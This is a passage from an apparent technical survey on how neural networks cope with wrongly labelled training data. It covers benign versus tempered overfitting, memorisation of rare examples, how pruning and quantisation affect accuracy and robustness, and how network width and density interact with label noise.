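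σ² (k*/n + n/R_{k*}).

The term k*/n is the usual error from estimating k* important weights from n noisy examples. The term n/R_{k*} is the noise that the tail adds to new predictions. If k* is not small compared with n, a fixed share of the noise variance reaches the predictions.

Suppose there are 1,000 examples, ten directions with variance 1, and a million directions with variance 0.00001. Then k* is 10, R is a million, and the sum is 0.01 + 0.001, so fitting every error exactly adds only about 1% of the noise variance to the test error, up to a constant. To match an error of size e on one example, the model adds a tiny weight along each of the million small directions, in proportion to that example's values there. Another input has unrelated values in those directions, so its prediction moves by only about 0.001e. A thousand such shifts with random signs mostly cancel, leaving a variance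 of 1,000 × 0.001² = 0.001 times that of the noise, which is the second term. If there were only about as many small directions as examples, the shifts would be much larger and the noise would damage predictions.

The large model's spare capacity thus makes the errors harmless. But the errors cancel only if they are independent of one another and of the important directions. An error that recurs whenever an important input is high looks like signal, and the model learns it.

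The overfitting also depends on how the variances fall off. If the data have infinitely many directions with fixed variances, it is harmless only for a narrow range of patterns, in which the variances shrink just fast enough for their sum to be finite. Harmless overfitting is much more common when the number of directions is finite but grows faster than the number of examples. Bartlett and colleagues note that their assumptions fail even for the linear approximation of very wide networks, so the theorem does not directly cover deep learning. Later work has widened the theory without removing the conditions. *Universality of Benign Overfitting in Binary Linear Classification* (Hashimoto, Volgushev and Zwiernik, 2025) extends it to linear classifiers trained on wrong labels, under broader assumptions about the data. *Benign Overfitting for General Norms and Distributions* (2026) shows that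 the outcome can change with the norm that training minimises and with whether the data follow a normal distribution.

### Benign, tempered and catastrophic overfitting

The effect of noisy training data can also fall between harmless and ruinous. *Benign, Tempered, or Catastrophic* (Mallinar, Simon and colleagues, 2022) classifies learning methods by their test error as the training set grows without limit at a fixed noise rate.

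| Kind of fit | Test error with unlimited data | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Benign | Approaches the best possible | Voting among a slowly growing number of neighbours; networks stopped early |
| Tempered | Settles above the best possible but below guessing | Copying the nearest neighbour; networks trained until they fit every label |
| Catastrophic | Reaches the level of guessing | Models at the double-descent peak |

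Nearest-neighbour rules show the difference in the running example. A one-nearest-neighbour classifier gives a new image the label of the most similar training image. With enough data, the nearest neighbour of a cat is another cat, but its label is wrong 20% of the time, so the classifier errs on about 20% of clean test images however much data it has. If the 15 nearest images vote instead, and all of them are cats, fewer than 8 have the correct label only about 0.4% of the time. Even then, "cat" usually gets the most votes because the wrong labels are spread over nine classes. The remaining error disappears if the number of voters grows with the data.

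Both classifiers keep the entire training set, including all 10,000 wrong labels. They differ only in how much one label influences a new prediction. *What Interpolators Store and What They Express* (2026) generalizes this. Every model that fits all its training labels stores the full noise, which is about 68,000 bits in the running example. The fit is benign if none of that noise shows up in predictions on new inputs, and tempered if a fixed fraction does. Counting stored bits therefore cannot distinguish the two cases, which is a problem for the compression view because it treats stored errors as the source of the harm.

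Mallinar and colleagues derived all three outcomes for kernel regression, which predicts a number from a weighted sum of an input's similarities to the training examples. Which outcome occurs depends on how quickly the kernel's eigenvalues shrink, which roughly measures how strongly the method favours smooth functions. If the i-th eigenvalue shrinks as i^(−α), with α above 1, and there is no ridge penalty, test error on noisy targets tends to ασ², where σ² is the noise variance. For the Laplace kernel in d dimensions, α is 1 + 1/d, so the excess error is σ²/d, or 10% of the noise variance in ten dimensions. The Gaussian kernel's eigenvalues shrink much faster, and its fit is catastrophic. A fixed positive ridge penalty makes the fit benign. The derivation uses approximations from statistical physics, and their simulations matched it closely.

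### Whether trained networks overfit benignly

Deep networks trained until they fit every label were tempered in these experiments. Mallinar and colleagues trained a wide ResNet to separate animals from vehicles in CIFAR-10, varying the share of flipped labels and the size of the training set. As the training sets grew, test error on clean labels settled at a nonzero level that rose by about one percentage point for each extra point of wrong labels. Such a network is about as sensitive to random errors as the one-nearest-neighbour classifier. Networks were also tempered with all ten classes, and even on a synthetic task where the correct answer was always the same.

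On a two-digit version of SVHN, a set of house-number photographs, ResNets stopped at the best point in training approached zero test error as the data grew, even with many wrong labels, while the same kind of network trained to the end stayed tempered. This agrees with the compression view that fitting the errors causes the harm, but it gives no reason to use a smaller network. All the datasets were of moderate size, and Mallinar and colleagues left open whether very large models behave differently.

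*Deep Double Descent via Smooth Interpolation* (2022) offers a possible reason for the tempered result. The largest networks tested were smooth around each training point, including those with wrong labels. Smoothness usually helps large networks, but here it made them confidently give the wrong answer to inputs close to a mislabelled image. Overfitting is harmless only if the error stays confined to the image itself.

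Theoretical work on networks suggests that the conditions for benign overfitting are demanding. *Harmful Overfitting in Sobolev Spaces* (2026) describes a result for two-layer networks learning a constant answer from partly flipped labels. With n training examples, overfitting was benign when the input dimension was at least of the order of n² log n, but only tempered in one dimension. For 50,000 images, n² log n is about 27 billion, while a CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 numbers. Benign overfitting may be possible in fewer dimensions, but the proof covers one simple task and does not show that overfitting is benign on ordinary images.

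The best recent evidence that large models cope with bad data comes from *When is early stopping beneficial under label noise?* (2026), which hypothesises that large, competitive image networks do not benefit from early stopping even when many labels are wrong. In its experiments, the larger networks reached their best test performance after fitting all the random labels, and got little worse afterwards. This contradicts the theory of shallow networks, in which fitting the noise eventually hurts, and is in tension with the SVHN result. Part of the difference may come from one of the training sets, which has 2,800 cats and 2,800 dogs with correct labels and 1,400 automobiles with random ones. Memorising the automobiles may interfere little with telling cats from dogs, whereas randomly mislabelled cats would lie among the correctly labelled ones. The hypothesis does not imply benign overfitting,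 because a network can perform best after memorising the noisy labels and still do worse than one trained on clean labels.

Under this argument, noise is therefore harmless only when the data meet certain conditions, and trained image networks mostly seem not to meet them fully. The evidence also comes almost entirely from images and synthetic data with randomly wrong labels, so it does not establish how damaged inputs or errors in text affect large models.

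### Occam's razor and the counting of parameters

Belkin and colleagues argue that double descent follows Occam's razor, the advice to prefer simpler explanations, even though the model with more weights does better. They regard the smoothest function that fits the data as the simplest explanation, and a larger family of functions contains smoother ones. *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different* (2025) holds that double descent is neither new nor peculiar to deep networks. It argues that larger networks have a greater volume of flat solutions, where small changes to the weights have little effect on the loss, so training finds these solutions more easily.

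The number of weights was never a reliable measure of simplicity. Sterkenburg and colleagues cite the family of curves sin(αx), which has a single parameter α. Choosing α can make the curve's sign match any pattern of labels on any number of suitably placed points. The classical guarantees concern whole families, so they can hold for a small family even if every function in it is complicated. Double descent does not contradict the classical theorems, because they give conditions that guarantee good generalisation, and a method can generalise well without meeting them.

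The old razor, the two-part code, leaves the 10,000 wrong labels in the running example as exceptions, whereas the new one selects the simplest model that fits every label, including the wrong ones. Zhu and Srebro's worst case for the shortest perfect fit shows that the new razor is unsafe without further assumptions.

*Deep lifts* (Madhow and Wang, 2026) supplies one such assumption and derives a guarantee from it. The guarantee covers a network drawn at random from all weight settings that fit the training data, with no preference for simplicity. If a much smaller network of width w and depth d could explain the data, the error of a random network of width W and depth D is at most on the order of wdWD/n. This is because the small network can sit inside the large one in very many ways, so settings that behave like it dominate the random draw. The guarantee therefore still depends on a short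 explanation of the data, even though nobody shrinks the model. With a constant share ε of corrupted labels, however, the bound becomes proportional to Wε. Ignoring constants and logarithms, at 20% corruption it exceeds 100% once the network is more than five units wide, so it gives no guarantee for the running example.

Sterkenburg and colleagues discuss three possible reasons why simple models might generalise: the world itself is simple, people collect and organise data in ways that leave simple patterns in them, or the assumption of simplicity holds only in certain domains. They endorse none of these, and consider the first too strong to base an explanation on. The third has some support. They cite Teney and colleagues, who found that the simplicity bias of standard networks is close to ideal for image classification but poorly suited to some other tasks, such as learning from tables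 of data. A large network's success with noisy photographs may therefore depend partly on the properties of photographs.

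## The argument that compression discards rare cases along with errors

One objection to compression is that collections of photographs also contain many rare cases, which it can discard along with errors. Suppose a training set has thousands of ordinary cats, one of them wrongly labelled "ship", and a single hairless cat that looks more like a dog but is correctly labelled "cat". The rule that fits the other images predicts neither label. In the two-part code both images are exceptions, and each takes about 5 bits, so a constraint tight enough to exclude the wrong label tends to exclude the hairless cat too. The network then misclassifies other hairless cats, and if the data contain enough rare kinds of image, clean test accuracy falls.

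### The long tail

*Does Learning Require Memorization?* (Feldman, 2019) builds a theory on this observation. The theory models each class as a mixture of groups. A class of bird images, for example, includes many species, photographed close up, in foliage or in the sky. A few groups are common, and the many rare ones form the long tail. Feldman assumes that a classifier may be unable to label a group reliably until it has trained on at least one example from it, and that fitting this example also helps it label the rest of the group.

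Suppose half of all images come from 25,000 groups, each of which supplies one image in 50,000, and the other half come from more than a billion groups so rare that none is likely to turn up again. A training set of 50,000 images then contains about 9,200 images that are the only example of one of the more common groups, and about 25,000 from the extremely rare groups. Storing the 9,200 labels improves accuracy because their groups supply about 18% of all new images, while storing the other 25,000 gains almost nothing. But a classifier can't distinguish the useful images from the useless ones using the training set, so it gets the full benefit only if it stores all 34,200 labels.

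For correctly labelled data, Feldman proves that any training method satisfies

expected error ≥ best possible error + τ₁ × (expected number of one-off training examples the classifier gets wrong).

Here τ₁ is the average share of the data that a group supplies, given that it appeared exactly once in training:

τ₁ = E[α²(1 − α)^(n−1)] / E[α(1 − α)^(n−1)],

where α is a group's frequency and n the number of training examples. The factor α(1 − α)^(n−1) is proportional to the chance that a group of frequency α appears exactly once. In the Zipf distribution, a standard model of long-tailed data, the i-th most common group has a frequency proportional to 1/i. With 50,000 groups and 50,000 examples, about 17% of the examples are the only ones from their group. A classifier that does not fit them makes about 7 percentage points more errors than the best possible one, which errs about 15% of the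 time when there are ten classes.

Wrong labels weaken this result, but it still holds. Feldman shows that the extra error from not fitting a one-off example is proportional to the margin by which its given label is more likely to be correct than any other label. In the running example, if the other images give no clue, the margin is 0.8 − 0.022, or about 0.78. If the images followed the Zipf distribution above, about 8,500 of them would be one-offs and about 1,700 of those would be mislabeled, but the best policy would still be to store all 8,500. Even with 80% symmetric noise, the margin is 0.11, so storing them would still help a little.

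The other 8,300 or so wrong labels would belong to groups with more than one example. An ordinary cat labelled "ship" resembles many images labelled "cat", so a classifier can infer the right label. Feldman accepts that memorising the wrong label is unnecessary in such cases and can do harm. The objection therefore applies to groups with one or a few examples, and it matters more when a dataset has more of these groups.

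Feldman measures the memorisation of a training example as the probability that the trained classifier predicts its label, minus the same probability when that example is left out of training. Feldman treats regularisation and model compression as limits on this difference, while acknowledging that this is somewhat simplistic for compression. On a problem with ten classes, 5,000 groups and 50,000 examples, limiting the difference to one half adds about 1.5 points of error. With only 10,000 examples, it adds 3.5 points. The same limit can therefore add more than twice as much error for a minority that supplies 10,000 of 60,000 images as for the majority.

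### Memorised images that help

Feldman and Zhang (2020), in *What Neural Networks Memorize and Why*, looked for such images in real datasets. They trained 4,000 ResNet-50 networks on random 70% subsets of CIFAR-100, and 2,000 on subsets of ImageNet. They gave each training image a memorisation score by comparing the networks that had trained on it with those that had not. On ImageNet, about 32% of the training images scored at least 0.3. Removing them lowered test accuracy by about 3.4 percentage points, compared with 2.6 for removing the same number of random images. The highest-scoring images were a mix of unusual, ambiguous and mislabelled examples.

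They also found 1,015 pairs of a training image and a test image in CIFAR-100 where training on the first raised accuracy on the second by at least 15 points. Leaving out the training images in these pairs lowered test accuracy from 76.1% to 73.5%. Nearly all of the loss fell on the 888 test images in the pairs, where accuracy dropped from 72.1% to 45.4%. The theory predicts this, since a stored rare example should help only with the few images that resemble it. The effect was above 40 points in fewer than a fifth of the pairs, and those were almost always near-duplicates or photographs from one series, so part of the benefit comes from how people assembled the dataset.

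A high memorisation score does not show whether an image is rare or mislabelled. According to the survey *SoK* (2023), useful memorised images differ from useless ones in their effect on test examples. Feldman and Zhang conclude that compression is likely to hurt under-represented groups most, but they did not compress any networks, and they describe the data as mostly free of noise.

### Where pruned and unpruned networks disagree

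Hooker, Courville and colleagues (2019), in *What Do Compressed Deep Neural Networks Forget?*, compared compressed and uncompressed networks. They trained 30 unpruned networks and 30 pruned networks at each of several sparsities, gradually removing the smallest weights during training. For each test image, they compared the most common prediction of the 30 unpruned networks with that of the 30 pruned ones and flagged the image if the two differed. This comparison doesn't require correct labels. They also checked whether each class's accuracy changed by more or less than the overall accuracy. The table gives their results for a ResNet-50 on ImageNet.

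| Compression | Test accuracy | Classes with a significant relative change (of 1,000) | Disagreement images (of 50,000) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 76.7% | – | – |
| 30% sparsity | 76.5% | 68 | 1,819 |
| 50% sparsity | 75.9% | 170 | 2,193 |
| 70% sparsity | 75.0% | 372 | 3,073 |
| 90% sparsity | 72.6% | 637 | 5,136 |
| 16-bit weights | 76.7% | 58 | 2,019 |
| 8-bit fixed-point weights | 76.5% | 119 | 2,093 |

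At the 5% significance threshold Hooker and colleagues used, chance alone would flag about 50 of 1,000 classes, so 30% sparsity and 16-bit weights had almost no detectable effect on classes. Storing weights in 16 bits barely changes a network, so most of the 2,000 or so disagreement images in that row probably reflect ordinary variation between sets of networks. The effect of 90% sparsity is far too large for chance or ordinary variation to explain. The classes that lost ground lost much more, on average, than the others gained.

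On CIFAR-10 the effect was small. At 90% sparsity, accuracy fell from 94.5% to 94.1%, two of the ten classes changed significantly, and 216 of the 10,000 test images were disagreement images. Hooker and colleagues suspect that the pruned network still had enough weights for such a simple task. If so, experiments on CIFAR-10 may understate the harm from compression on data with more classes and more rare groups.

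The disagreement images were hard for all the networks. Even an unpruned network correctly classified only 39.8% of the ImageNet disagreement images found at 90% sparsity. Hooker and colleagues asked 85 people to describe 1,230 ImageNet images without telling them which were disagreement images. The label was wrong or inadequate for 20% of the disagreement images and 9% of the others. About 44% of the disagreement images required a fine distinction, such as between a rock crab and a fiddler crab, against 9% of the others. Disagreement images were also more likely to show several objects (59% against 40%), but no more likely to be blurred or otherwise damaged.

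This mixture of wrong labels and difficult but valid cases fits the objection well. But the images come from a test set in which Northcutt and colleagues found many wrong labels, so some of the pruned networks' answers that were marked wrong may have been correct.

### Altered inputs at test time

Hooker and colleagues also tested the pruned ImageNet networks on damaged photographs. At 90% sparsity, accuracy on images with impulse noise, which scatters extreme pixel values across the image, fell from 42.2% to 25.3%, a relative loss of 40%. On images with changed brightness, it fell only from 69.5% to 64.1%. Accuracy on clean images fell by about 5% in relative terms, so testing on clean images alone would have missed most of the loss on noisy ones.

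Compressed language models show a similar gap. In *Robustness Challenges in Model Distillation and Pruning for Natural Language Understanding*, Du, Mukherjee and colleagues (2021) pruned BERT-base, a language model with 109 million weights, during fine-tuning. They also tested smaller models made by distillation, which trains a small model to imitate a large one. The models performed two tasks: MNLI, which involves judging how one sentence bears on another, and QQP, which involves judging whether two questions mean the same. Each task has a matching test set, HANS for MNLI and PAWS-wiki for QQP, on which models that rely on superficial clues do badly.

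| Model | MNLI | HANS | QQP | PAWS-wiki |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-base | 84.2% | 59.8% | 90.9% | 48.9% |
| Pruned to 60% sparsity | 83.4% | 52.8% | 90.2% | 45.9% |
| DistilBERT (distilled) | 82.3% | 51.2% | 89.9% | 48.1% |
| MiniLM (distilled) | 83.1% | 51.4% | 89.9% | 46.8% |
| Six-layer model, not distilled | 81.6% | 52.2% | 90.0% | 46.4% |

On HANS the compressed models do little better than guessing, although BERT-base was not far above that level itself. Removing 28 of BERT-base's 144 attention heads, the units that relate words to one another, left MNLI accuracy at about 84% but cut HANS accuracy to between 53.7% and 55.5%. Du and colleagues conclude that distillation contributes to the weakness. Their figures support this only weakly, since small models made without distillation fell behind almost as far. The gap between easy and hard MNLI examples also widened with pruning, from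 16.1 points at 40% sparsity to 22.7 at 85%. Du and colleagues attribute this to shortcuts, clues that work for most of the training data but not in general. A shortcut takes little space to store, so limiting a model's size may favour it.

### Whether the pruning method is to blame

Diffenderfer, Bartoldson and colleagues (2021) argue in *A Winning Hand* that such losses come from poor compression methods, and that a network can be compact, accurate and robust at once if it starts out large enough. They trained several networks on CIFAR-10 with six pruning methods, at sparsities from 50% to 95%, and tested them on ordinary images and CIFAR-10-C, a version of the test set with 15 kinds of damage.

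- **Traditional pruning** removes small weights once after training or gradually during it, as Hooker and colleagues did. Accuracy on damaged images fell below that of the unpruned network, especially at high sparsity.
- **Rewinding** removes a fifth of the weights, returns the learning-rate schedule (and in one version the weights too) to an early point in training, trains again and repeats. It brought moderate gains on damaged images and matched or slightly improved clean accuracy.
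- **Pruning at initialisation** never trains the weights. It searches a randomly initialised network for the connections worth keeping. It brought the largest gains on damaged images, sometimes with slightly lower clean accuracy.

They also added wave patterns of different frequencies to the images. At 80% sparsity, traditional pruning raised the error rate by up to 10 points over the unpruned network for some patterns, and pruning at initialisation lowered it by up to 50 points for others. Their best single network, a wide ResNet-18 at 96% sparsity trained on randomly distorted images, reached 91.2% accuracy on CIFAR-10-C. An unpruned ResNeXt-29 trained on similarly distorted images scored more than 2 points lower. Six pruned networks totalling 54 MB reached 96.8% on ordinary images and 92.75% on damaged ones. The best earlier model took up 94 MB and scored 94.9% and 92.2%.

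These results show that compact and robust networks are possible, at least for CIFAR images, but they don't show that removing weights makes them robust. The rewinding methods retrain the network after every pruning round, and reaching 95% sparsity takes about 14 rounds, so under Diffenderfer and colleagues' settings the pruned network gets roughly 14 times as much training as the unpruned one. The robustness of networks pruned at initialisation is harder to explain by extra training, and Diffenderfer and colleagues leave open why only some methods work. They did not test ImageNet, where Hooker and colleagues found the greatest harm.

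In a December 2025 study, Da Silva and colleagues also found that compression often helps. They adapted three ImageNet-trained networks (ResNet-50, VGG-19 and MobileNetV2) to CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 and compressed them in 15 ways. The table gives averages over the three networks. Error on damaged images is relative to the original network, so a figure below 100 is an improvement.

| Technique | CIFAR-10 clean accuracy | CIFAR-10 error on damaged images | CIFAR-100 clean accuracy | CIFAR-100 error on damaged images |
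|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 85.2% | 100 | 69.1% | 100 |
| Pruning to 50% sparsity | 88.2% | 88.0 | 70.1% | 98.0 |
| Weight clustering (16 shared values) | 87.6% | 89.6 | 69.7% | 96.5 |
| 8-bit conversion after training | 84.2% | 105.5 | 64.4% | 109.0 |
| Quantisation-aware training | 88.3% | 88.1 | 72.7% | 94.6 |
| Quantisation-aware training, then 8-bit conversion | 73.5% | 141.8 | 58.5% | 117.2 |

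Quantisation-aware training, which simulates low-precision weights while the network is still learning, did well on its own. It did badly when followed by conversion to 8 bits, unless pruning or clustering was also used. Pruning and clustering did well too, but both involve further training, and accuracy on clean images also rose. On CIFAR-10, pruning cut the error rate on clean images by about a fifth and on damaged images by only 12%, so the improvement on damaged images may be a by-product of a better-trained network.

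Da Silva and colleagues ranked pruning and quantisation in the opposite order from Hooker and colleagues, but the comparisons differ. Hooker and colleagues compared 90% sparsity with 8-bit weights on ImageNet, while Da Silva and colleagues pruned only half the weights and used easier data. Pruning seems fairly safe at moderate sparsity if the network gets more training, and risky at high sparsity with traditional methods. Quantisation after training usually does modest harm. Distillation did badly in the language tests, and none of these image studies included it.

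### Harm at high sparsity

*Pruning's Effect on Generalization Through the Lens of Training and Regularization* (Jin, Carbin and colleagues, 2022) found that pruning does not have to sacrifice difficult examples. The researchers sorted the training images into 20 groups by the distance between the network's predictions and the labels early in training. Images with a large distance influence the final network most. Most of these images are useful, but a small share have ambiguous or wrong labels, so the distance, much like Feldman's score, does not separate rare cases from errors.

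At the sparsity with the best validation accuracy, no group of training images had a higher average loss than in the unpruned network. The loss changed most on the most influential fifth of the images, by 3.5 to 71 times as much as on the rest. Pruning at this level thus helped the network fit the kind of image that, according to the objection, it should drop. Harm appeared at the highest sparsity that still gave better test accuracy than no pruning, but only on CIFAR-10, for a ResNet-20 at 83% sparsity and a VGG-16 at 99%. In those two networks, the training loss rose for most groups, and especially for some of the influential ones.

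This only partly answers Hooker and colleagues, who measured accuracy on test images, class by class. Jin and colleagues measured the loss on training images grouped by influence, and a rare class could lose accuracy even if every influence group improved. Jin and colleagues also pruned with learning-rate rewinding, which includes much extra training, while Hooker and colleagues pruned gradually within a single training run. The sparsity at which harm begins seems to depend on the pruning method, the size of the original network and the difficulty of the data.

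### What altered test inputs reveal about bad training data

None of the studies of altered inputs added wrong labels to the training data. The results of Diffenderfer and colleagues and Da Silva and colleagues therefore don't support the claim that compression filters out errors, and the losses that Hooker and colleagues and Du and colleagues found don't count against it.

These tests show that average accuracy can hide a loss concentrated in a few classes or kinds of input. A compressed network trained on data with wrong labels could score higher overall on clean images because it ignored thousands of errors, and still do worse on rare groups. To measure this, researchers would need a training set in which they know both which labels are wrong and which images belong to rare groups. Jin and colleagues met the first condition by adding random wrong labels, and found that sparse networks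 can fit the original images much better than the mislabelled ones. But their figure for the original images is an average, and most of those images are ordinary, so it could hide a loss on the rare ones.

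## Does a narrower or sparser network learn better from wrong labels?

Pruning a trained network changes more than its size, because it usually involves extra training and the choice of weights to remove depends on what the network has learned. Narrowing the layers, or deleting random weights before training, isolates the effect of size. *Investigating the Impact of Model Width and Density on Generalization* (Xue, Whitecross and Mirzasoleiman, 2022) tests both methods on training sets with wrong labels and analyzes a simple model theoretically. Networks of intermediate size did best when the labels were noisy enough or the data scarce enough. At 20% label noise on CIFAR-10, however, deleting weights did not help.

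### Three parts of the test error

Their model predicts a number from d random inputs. The correct target is a weighted sum of the inputs, and each training target also contains random noise of variance σ². Training sets only the output weights and leaves the weights of the p hidden units random, as in Belkin and colleagues' clearest case of double descent, but here with weight decay of strength λ. The squared error on clean test targets splits into bias, clean variance and noise variance. Bias falls as the network gets wider. Clean variance, which would remain if the training targets were exact, rises and then falls. Noise variance, which the noise in the targets adds, keeps growing with width.

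Xue and colleagues solved the case in which the number of training examples, n, is far larger than d. The variance caused by noise is then proportional to κ = σ²/(n/d). The network estimates d quantities from n examples, so it averages the noise over roughly n/d examples for each quantity. Doubling the data therefore has the same effect as halving the noise variance σ².

Noise variance grows with width because a wider network follows its training targets more closely. The random hidden layer passes on each direction in the input space with some strength s. Along that direction, training recovers a share s/(s + λ₀) of whatever the targets contain, where λ₀ = λ/(n/d). It recovers signal and noise alike, so the test error is the average over all directions of

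(λ₀/(s + λ₀))² + κ(s/(s + λ₀))².

The left-hand term is the signal that the network misses, which covers bias and clean variance, and the right-hand term is the noise variance. Adding hidden units increases s, so the network misses less signal and lets in more noise. For λ₀ = 1 and κ = 0.5, the formulas give these values:

| Hidden units per input | Bias | Clean variance | Noise variance | Total error |
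|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.610 | 0.065 | 0.056 | 0.731 |
| 1 | 0.382 | 0.065 | 0.106 | 0.553 |
| 2 | 0.172 | 0.036 | 0.189 | 0.396 |
| 4 | 0.056 | 0.010 | 0.297 | 0.362 |
| 8 | 0.015 | 0.002 | 0.385 | 0.402 |
| 32 | 0.001 | 0.000 | 0.469 | 0.470 |

The error is lowest at about four hidden units per input, then climbs towards 0.5 as the network widens. Xue and colleagues call this late rise the final ascent because it follows the second fall in error in networks with double descent. Without noise in the targets, the error would keep falling.

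Stronger weight decay makes the final ascent more pronounced, which is surprising because weight decay is a standard remedy for noise. Along any one direction, the error is lowest when s = λ₀/κ, so a stronger penalty increases the best width. It also lowers the error at that width, towards 0.333 in this example, while the error of an infinitely wide network stays at 0.5.

The ascent depends on keeping λ₀ fixed as the network widens. A wider layer can produce the same output with smaller weights, so the same penalty restrains it less. If λ₀ grows in proportion to the width, the ascent disappears from the formula. In *More is Better in Modern Machine Learning*, Simon, Karkada and colleagues (2023) extended an earlier theorem by Nakkiran and colleagues on tuned weight decay. They proved that, for models that train only the output weights, adding hidden units never raises the test error if each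 width uses its best penalty, whatever the true function. The proof starts from an approximate formula for the error, which closely matched experiments on synthetic data and CIFAR-10.

Simon and colleagues also found that, for kernel models of MNIST, SVHN and CIFAR-10, the best penalty on the original labels was close to zero. When they added label noise, the best models did not fit the training data exactly.

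### Deleting weights as a form of weight decay

In the model above, each hidden unit has a single trainable weight, so deleting a weight is the same as deleting a unit. To separate density from width, Xue and colleagues placed the trained layer between two random ones, so that each hidden unit connects to the output through many trainable weights. They kept a random fraction α of those weights and fixed the rest at zero. They proved that, in a very large network, this has the same effect on test error as keeping all the weights and dividing the strength of weight decay by α.

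Deleting weights at random increases the weight decay penalty because the remaining weights must be larger to have the same effect on the output. Suppose a hidden unit loses three quarters of its trainable weights. For the unit to have the same influence on the output, each remaining weight must be four times as large, so its square is sixteen times as large. Weight decay penalises the sum of the squares, which is four times as large because only a quarter of the weights remain. Random deletion leaves nearly the same fraction of weights, α, for every hidden unit, so the penalty on the whole network rises by the same factor of 1/α.

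In the example, a dense network with eight hidden units per input has an error of 0.402, and keeping only a quarter of its weights lowers the error to 0.344. A network with 32 units per input that keeps a sixteenth of its weights has an error of 0.336. Both sparse networks have half as many trainable weights as the best dense network in the table. But making weight decay four or sixteen times as strong would lower the error by exactly as much.

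In this model, deleting weights works by strengthening weight decay, so it doesn't improve accuracy for someone who can already tune weight decay, although it does make the network smaller. It should also have no effect when there is no weight decay to strengthen. *Generalized equivalences between subsampling and ridge regularization* (2023) lists dropout, early stopping, noisy training and random sketching among other methods that researchers have linked to the same penalty.

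Real networks did not follow the theory exactly. Xue and colleagues trained a ResNet-34, at a quarter of its usual width, on CIFAR-10 with 50% symmetric noise. They varied weight decay at full density, then varied density at a weight decay of 0.0005. Test loss was U-shaped in both cases, but reducing density achieved a lower minimum than strengthening weight decay. In a separate sweep of widths and densities on MNIST without weight decay, the sparsest networks had the highest accuracy, although the theorem predicts no effect in that setting. Deleting weights therefore seems to have an effect that weight decay does not, at least in networks that train all their layers. The direct comparison covers only one architecture, dataset and noise level, and Xue and colleagues do not identify the extra effect.

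### Image networks at different noise levels

The density experiments show when a sparser network does better than the full one. The Stanford Cars images came from web searches, which introduced real labelling errors. Many of the wrongly labelled images were no longer available, so the noise levels fell from a nominal 40% and 80% to 29% and 71%.

| Training set | Label noise | Density with the lowest test loss |
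|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0% | Full |
| MNIST | 50% | Intermediate |
| CIFAR-10 | 20% | Full |
| CIFAR-10 | 40% | Intermediate |
| Stanford Cars | 29% | Intermediate |
| Stanford Cars | 71% | Intermediate |

The running example resembles the third row. Xue and colleagues shuffled the labels of the chosen images, so 20% noise means about 18% wrong labels, as in Zhang and colleagues' experiment. The full network had the lowest loss at that level.

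The threshold for width depends on the other settings. Xue and colleagues trained ResNet-34 networks of different widths on a fifth of CIFAR-10 (10,000 images) with a squared-error loss. At 20% noise, raising the weight decay from 0.0005 to 0.001 changed ordinary double descent into a final ascent. With the more usual cross-entropy loss, the same amount of data and a weight decay of 0.001, there was no final ascent even at 60% noise. It appeared only when they cut the training set to a twentieth (2,500 images). On MNIST at 60% noise, it appeared with a twentieth of the images but not with half of them. It also appeared in vision transformers, a different kind of image network, and more data again reduced it.

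More data does not always help. In numerical experiments with the simple model, a network with 10,000 hidden units had a noise variance of 0.25σ² at 0.2 examples per input, 10.5σ² at one and 0.33σ² at four. Adding examples when there are fewer examples than inputs can therefore create a final ascent. Extra data starts to help once examples outnumber inputs.

Patterned (asymmetric) label errors had a stronger effect than random (symmetric) ones on CIFAR-10. With the full training set, cross-entropy loss and a weight decay of 0.0005, asymmetric noise produced a final ascent at both 30% and 40%, while symmetric noise did not at 40%. There was no clear difference between the two types on CIFAR-100.

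Most of these findings concern test loss, which can rise without any fall in accuracy if a network becomes more confident in its mistakes. In the sweeps of width and density, the sparsest networks had the highest accuracy on both MNIST and CIFAR-10, so sparsity helped accuracy as well as loss. The evidence for narrower networks is weaker, because higher loss in wide networks does not show how many more images they misclassify.

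Xue and colleagues also tested whether larger networks learn smoother functions, as Belkin and colleagues had proposed to explain double descent. They trained convolutional networks of several widths to separate dogs from airplanes and calculated an upper limit on how sharply each network's output could change with its input. As networks became wider or denser, this limit fell with clean labels but rose with 40% label noise, so wrong labels can reverse the advantage that large networks get from smoothness.

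*SAFE* (2025) trained a ResNet-20 on CIFAR-10 with 25%, 50% or 75% of the labels corrupted, using an optimiser that forces the network to a chosen sparsity during training. Accuracy tended to rise with sparsity, but most of the loss caused by the wrong labels remained. A version that also favoured flat solutions scored 10 to 30 points higher at the same sparsities.

### Why wide and sparse beats narrow and dense

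Golubeva, Neyshabur and Gur-Ari (2020), in *Are wider nets better given the same number of parameters?*, tested the effect of width on clean labels by widening a network and deleting weights at random to keep the total constant. A standard ResNet-18 with 11.7 million weights reached 68.0% accuracy on ImageNet. A sparse version nearly three times as wide, with the same number of weights, reached 70.7%, close to the 70.9% of a dense network of that width with 90.7 million weights. Widening the sparse network further lowered its accuracy slightly, at about the width where it also began to fit its training data less well.

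The simple model offers an explanation. A narrow random layer passes on some directions of the input strongly and others weakly, and it loses some directions if it has fewer hidden units than inputs. No single penalty suits all of them, because a penalty strong enough to keep out the noise in a strong direction also removes the signal in a weak one. A wide layer passes on all directions almost equally, so one penalty, or one density, can suit them all. Golubeva and colleagues give a related explanation, that a wide sparse network is closer to an infinitely wide one at the start of training, and they found that this closeness correlates with better accuracy.

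Widening a network while keeping the number of weights constant does not always protect it against label noise, however. In Xue and colleagues' theory, widening lowers the error when the labels are clean, but at a noise level of κ = 0.64 the error either fell and then rose with width or rose throughout. Widening strengthens each direction by about the same factor as deleting weights strengthens the penalty, so a penalty that was too weak for the noise stays too weak. The best networks on noisy data were much wider than usual and kept a very small fraction of their weights.

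### Training methods made for noisy labels

Other remedies keep the network large and reduce the influence of suspect labels. In *Early-Learning Regularization Prevents Memorization of Noisy Labels*, Liu, Razavian and colleagues (2020) trained a ResNet-34 on CIFAR-10 with 40% of the labels flipped at random. Early in training, the network predicted the true class of many mislabelled images, but it later memorised the wrong labels. Once the network predicts the correctly labelled images confidently, they contribute less to the gradient, and the mislabelled images dominate it.

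The ELR method adds a term to the loss that favours agreement with the network's own earlier predictions. If a cat is labelled "ship", the earlier predictions mostly favour "cat", and the extra term cancels much of the pull towards "ship". For correctly labelled cats, the term maintains a pull towards "cat" that would otherwise fade.

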